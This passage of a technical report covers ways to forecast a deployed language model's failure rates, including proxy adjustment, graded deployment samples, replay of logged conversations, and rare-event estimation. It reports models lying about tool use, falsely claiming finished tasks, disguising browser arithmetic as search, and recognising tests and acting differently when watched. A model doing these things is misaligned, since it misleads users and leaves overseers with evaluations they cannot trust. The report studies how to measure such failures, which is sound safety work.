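0.102 × 0.714 = 0.073 ≤ error rate in Q ≤ 0.102 × 1.667 = 0.170

The true rate is outside this range because the assistant's bridge is −0.024 for messages without personal details. Ghassami and colleagues also give a version for bridges that can fall below zero by a known amount. An amount of 0.024 gives a range of 0.066–0.186, and 0.05 gives 0.059–0.203. The developer needs a reason for choosing the amount, since a bound can be as wrong as a point estimate.

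They derive a third range for two flawed proxies. With the substitution used here, this range allows W to affect the error directly and people to write differently in deployment, provided that X and W are unrelated within each group and both the bridge and the weights are non-negative. For the assistant, the range is 0.068–0.181, which again narrowly excludes the true error because of the negative value of m.

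A developer with several valid proxies can use the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. If that lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than sampling error can explain, at least one assumption must be false.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate the worst-case error of a fixed classifier in a population for which there are no data. The analyst draws a diagram of which variables affect which and marks the relationships that may differ in the new population. The method searches for the highest error among all models that match this diagram and reproduce the data from the known populations.

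The worst error rate seen so far isn't a safe upper limit. In one example, a classifier with error rates of 1% and 4% in two populations had an error rate of 49% in a third, because it relied on a variable that was noisier there. Another classifier had error rates of 3% and 5% in the first two populations and 4% in the third, because the relationships it relied on were the same in all three.

### Grading a random sample from deployment

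The most direct check is to grade some deployment answers. If the sample is random and the graders can recognise errors, their average is an unbiased estimate of the error rate at that time. It requires no proxy, no hidden groups and no link to the earlier evaluation. With 200 answers and a true rate of 0.186, the standard error is

√(0.186 × 0.814 / 200) = 0.0275

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.24. The proxy estimate from 2,000 evaluation records has a standard error of 0.017, which would take about 540 graded deployment answers to match. A developer who hasn't yet paid for either should therefore grade deployment answers if privacy rules allow it. The sample stops being random if many users refuse.

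Comparing the two estimates tests all the proxy assumptions at once, but with limited power. Their difference has a standard error of 0.032, so it has to exceed about 0.063 to be statistically significant. The test would detect the new intent, which makes the proxy estimate 0.071 too low, about half the time. It would detect the badly timed question, which makes the estimate 0.027 too high, about 13% of the time. More grading in deployment would increase the power only up to a limit, because the proxy estimate has its own sampling error.

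The developer can also combine the two. If both were unbiased, the most precise average would give the proxy estimate 73% of the weight. The table shows the typical error (root-mean-square) when the proxy estimate is in fact biased:

| Bias of the proxy estimate | Proxy alone | 200 grades alone | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.054 |

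The average beats the 200 grades alone only if the bias is below 0.032. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call this limit the bias threshold in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, and explain that no method of combining the estimates beats the unbiased one at every level of bias. The only evidence about the bias is the difference between the two estimates, which is at least as noisy as the unbiased estimate when the two are independent.

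A common compromise is to average the estimates only if they don't differ significantly, and otherwise to use the grades alone. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) calls this test-then-pool, and *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* (2023) develops a version that uses the data to choose the cut-off. The rule works well when the bias is close to zero or very large, but the test often misses a bias in between. For example, an estimate that is off by 0.038, as when people write differently, would pass a 5% test 78% of the time.

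Oberst and colleagues propose a smoother rule. The weight on the proxy estimate is

variance of the grades' average / (that variance + variance of the proxy estimate + difference²)

so it falls gradually as the estimates move apart. In their simulations, this rule had a higher bias threshold than the alternatives, and its worst-case error is at most a fixed multiple of the error from the unbiased estimate alone.

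The developer can also use the grades to correct predictions of the error. They average a prediction over all deployment messages, then add the average of L minus the prediction over the 200 graded answers. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any prediction fixed in advance, even one based on a bad proxy, but the gain in precision depends on how well the prediction matches individual errors. Using the recovered error rates of 0.104 and 0.268 for the two kinds of message reduces the standard error only from 0.0275 to 0.0269. Using the bridge instead raises it to 0.0284, because m isn't a prediction of individual errors.

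When a disagreement persists, the 200 conversations provide more information than their average alone. In the example with the new intent, if the developer can ask those users why they wrote, about 40 would mention checking a treatment plan. Their answers would reveal the missing group even if the two error estimates happened to agree in that sample.

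## How well logged conversations have predicted language-model failures

A deployed model's answers can be graded only after release. OpenAI tries to forecast a new model's failure rates before release by replaying users' conversations with an earlier model and having the new model answer instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares such forecasts with the rates after release, and is the strongest field evidence on predicting a language model's failures from logs. Unlike proxy adjustment, replay uses no proxy, bridge function or weights. It assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

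### Replaying conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation, as OpenAI calls the method, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search these answers for new kinds of failure.
4. Grade the answers for known kinds of failure, and use the share of failures as the forecast.
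5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

The forecast is the plain average of L over the replayed conversations. The replay covers only one answer per conversation, because simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine were mostly ways of misleading the user, such as claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded all the answers, so the forecasts predict what GPT-5 will flag as a failure. If it missed half of all failures both before and after release, the forecasts would look just as accurate.

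The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the replay software and revised the forecasts on 20 April 2026. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the results. The team later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, and both corrections made replay look worse. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

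### Forecasts compared with rates after release

In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts on which earlier models failed, and it was right in 7 (54%). It covers only some types of disallowed content. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

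A developer can't expect such high accuracy before release, because nobody knows then which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparable cases, replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Challenging Prompts missed six of the large changes. Three of those concerned extremism, where every model passed every test prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts.

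OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
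| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it were a search. Replay's forecast for it was 21 times too low, while assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast 3.2 times too low. For lying about tools, replay was almost exactly right, while assuming no change would again have given a forecast 3.2 times too low.

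Overall, replay did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. This score gives most weight to common failures, so a few categories determine the average. Replay would have scored better on average if the categories for fabricated facts and calculator hacking had been excluded, but only because of its forecast for lying about tools. Replay was more useful when rates changed a lot. It was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

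Replay can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is one fairly common failure, discovered in hindsight, so it is limited evidence that the search would find others.

### How much of the error comes from the mix of conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations changed or because the replay didn't reproduce the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from after the release:

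forecast / actual rate = (rate on GPT-5.2 conversations / rate on GPT-5.4 conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4 conversations / actual rate)

All the rates are for answers by GPT-5.4, and only the actual rate comes from the live product. The first bracket measures the effect of the change in conversations, and the second measures the effect of the test environment. These effects can partly cancel each other out.

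The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live product. They have since fixed the software.

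A factor of 2.5 is still large, because the health assistant's deployment error is only 1.8 times its evaluation error, and that difference was the reason for using a proxy. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 conversations also came from the same product, less than four months apart, so the users had little time to change. But changes in the users don't explain the whole factor, because GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier answers in the replayed conversations, and rates for rare failures contain a lot of sampling noise.

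The comparison also can't measure the effect of intent that the conversation doesn't reveal. The grader sees only the conversation, the new answer and the model's reasoning, so for a given conversation the user's unstated purpose can't affect the verdict. Covariate shift therefore holds almost by construction, and a change of users matters only if it changes what people write. If advice is dangerous because of an illness the user never mentioned, the grader will miss the danger both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

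Failure rates also varied while the same model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more between weeks than from one model to the next, but the reverse was true for the categories that varied most. Updates to the system prompt caused some of the weekly variation, so not all of it came from users. The variation is still some reason to replay the most recent conversations instead of a sample from several months, as Williams and colleagues did.

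OpenAI now forecasts the effect of replacing a model by comparing two replays. For the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, it had both models continue the same GPT-5.5 conversations, so any environment error that affects both equally cancels out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. For GPT-5.5, replayed and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the replay software had since changed too much.

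### Users missing from the logs

The main study includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees, and people who use the models through other companies' software.

These gaps could matter a good deal for health questions, because someone with an embarrassing symptom may prefer a Temporary Chat and someone with worrying test results may attach them. The logs fail the coverage condition for ChatGPT as a whole if some purposes occur only in the missing conversations, and they have the wrong mix of purposes if some are more common there. The rates after release leave out the same conversations, so the measured accuracy of the forecasts doesn't cover them.

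Logs also can't include people who start using a model because it can do something new. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that replay would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, but they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

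Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher failure rate 64% of the time. Conversations from volunteers who had used much older models therefore still provided much of the information about failure rates.

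Individual estimates can be much further off. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis of five models, found that 95% of WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Estimates were worst for six categories linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

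WildChat prompts reproduced one recent failure, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at about the rate seen in real use, even though the original conversations were with models that predated the behaviour. A public dataset can therefore reveal a new model's faults if its prompts create situations where those faults can occur.

Outside auditors also can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps show whether the model misled the user on purpose. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

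Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in an earlier ranking by Petri, a tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This doesn't show that either ranking predicts failures in use, because the other companies' actual rates weren't available. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models.

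### When the model can recognise a test

The assumption of unchanged behaviour fails if the model recognises a test and acts differently. Suppose the health assistant makes a third fewer errors when it is being tested, whoever is asking. The evaluation then records error rates of 0.04 for people who are studying and 0.18 for people making a decision. With a perfect proxy, the estimate is

0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.124

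The true rate is 0.186. Holding out another test population would not reveal the problem if the model recognised that test too.

Most traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that 5.1% of replayed conversations were labelled as tests. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. An evaluation in which testers type their own health questions would lack many of these clues.

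The model in this experiment only sorted transcripts, so the result shows that tests are recognisable, not that recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that internal activity differed between test and deployment prompts in all six models it studied. There is some evidence that models also use this information. On alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored in 62–76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

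The resulting bias could go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The size of this effect is also uncertain. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 role-play prompts to look more like ordinary use. The share of deceptive answers fell by an average of about 25 percentage points across six models. But the rewriting may have changed the task as well as its appearance. In one example, an instruction to play an employee who spreads rumours became a request for advice on spreading them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a contrary finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' behaviour changed little when the models mentioned being tested.

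Replaying logged conversations reduces the problem of models recognising tests but doesn't remove it. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using another language model to imitate the responses of the software tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the check can't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

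Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41–51% of Astra's samples in its own tests, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### Failures too rare to appear in the logs

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but a widely used model could produce it every day.

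Researchers can estimate the chance of a rare failure on a particular prompt by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer from this version gets the weight

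chance that the original model gives this answer / chance that the unsafe version gives it

Adding up these weights and dividing by the number of answers gives an estimate of how often the original model gives harmful answers. For example, if 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. This method applies importance weighting to the model's answers instead of its inputs.

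Angell and colleagues tested the method on small models with published weights. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The researchers also showed why a single answer per prompt can be misleading. Only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests produced a harmful answer when Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each, but 74% produced at least one when it answered each request 10,000 times.

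Rewording one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, without changing its meaning, raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The rate of a rare failure in deployment may therefore depend mainly on a few phrasings and how often people use them. A proxy estimate could miss a change in how people with the same intent phrase their requests.

To forecast the worst case among n new prompts, Angell and colleagues use

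chance that at least one prompt exceeds risk t = 1 − (share of prompts with risk at or below t)ⁿ

If 1 in 10,000 prompts exceeds t, a set of 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If the users change and the share doubles, the chance rises to 86%. The forecasts closely matched the results for unseen prompts, but Angell and colleagues had split one set of reworded requests at random into evaluation and deployment sets, so the test involved no change of population.

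Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid having to build an unsafe version of the model. They sample only from the original and devote more of their computation to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and chemistry to estimate how likely rare outputs are and to study what they have in common.

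*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers how to score such estimates when the true probabilities lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The score has to account for both underestimates, which can hide a real failure, and overestimates, which waste auditors' time.

These methods estimate the chance of failure on a given input, while deployment logs show how common each input is. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same distinction and studies only a fixed input. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating failure rates over realistic everyday prompts as future work.

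### The missing test of proxy adjustment

No published study appears to have applied proxy adjustment to a language model's users and compared the estimate with the actual error rate. The experiments in the closest recent work, *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, did not involve users of a language model.

Replay could supply much of what such a test needs. A developer could ask some users about their purpose, have the model answer those users' messages and a sample from a different group, and hide the grades for the second group's answers. Producing all the answers in the same environment would remove the largest source of error in OpenAI's forecasts. The developer could then compare the second group's hidden error rate with the uncorrected estimate, the estimate weighted by recorded attributes, and the proxy estimate.

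The graders would need to know something about the users that isn't in their messages. Otherwise, no hidden factor could affect the verdict. The failures would also have to be fairly common. Even fabricated facts, the most common of the 20 failures in GPT-5.4, would appear only about six times in 2,000 answers, too few to estimate a bridge. Risky health advice would be a better choice, because graders find it far more often.
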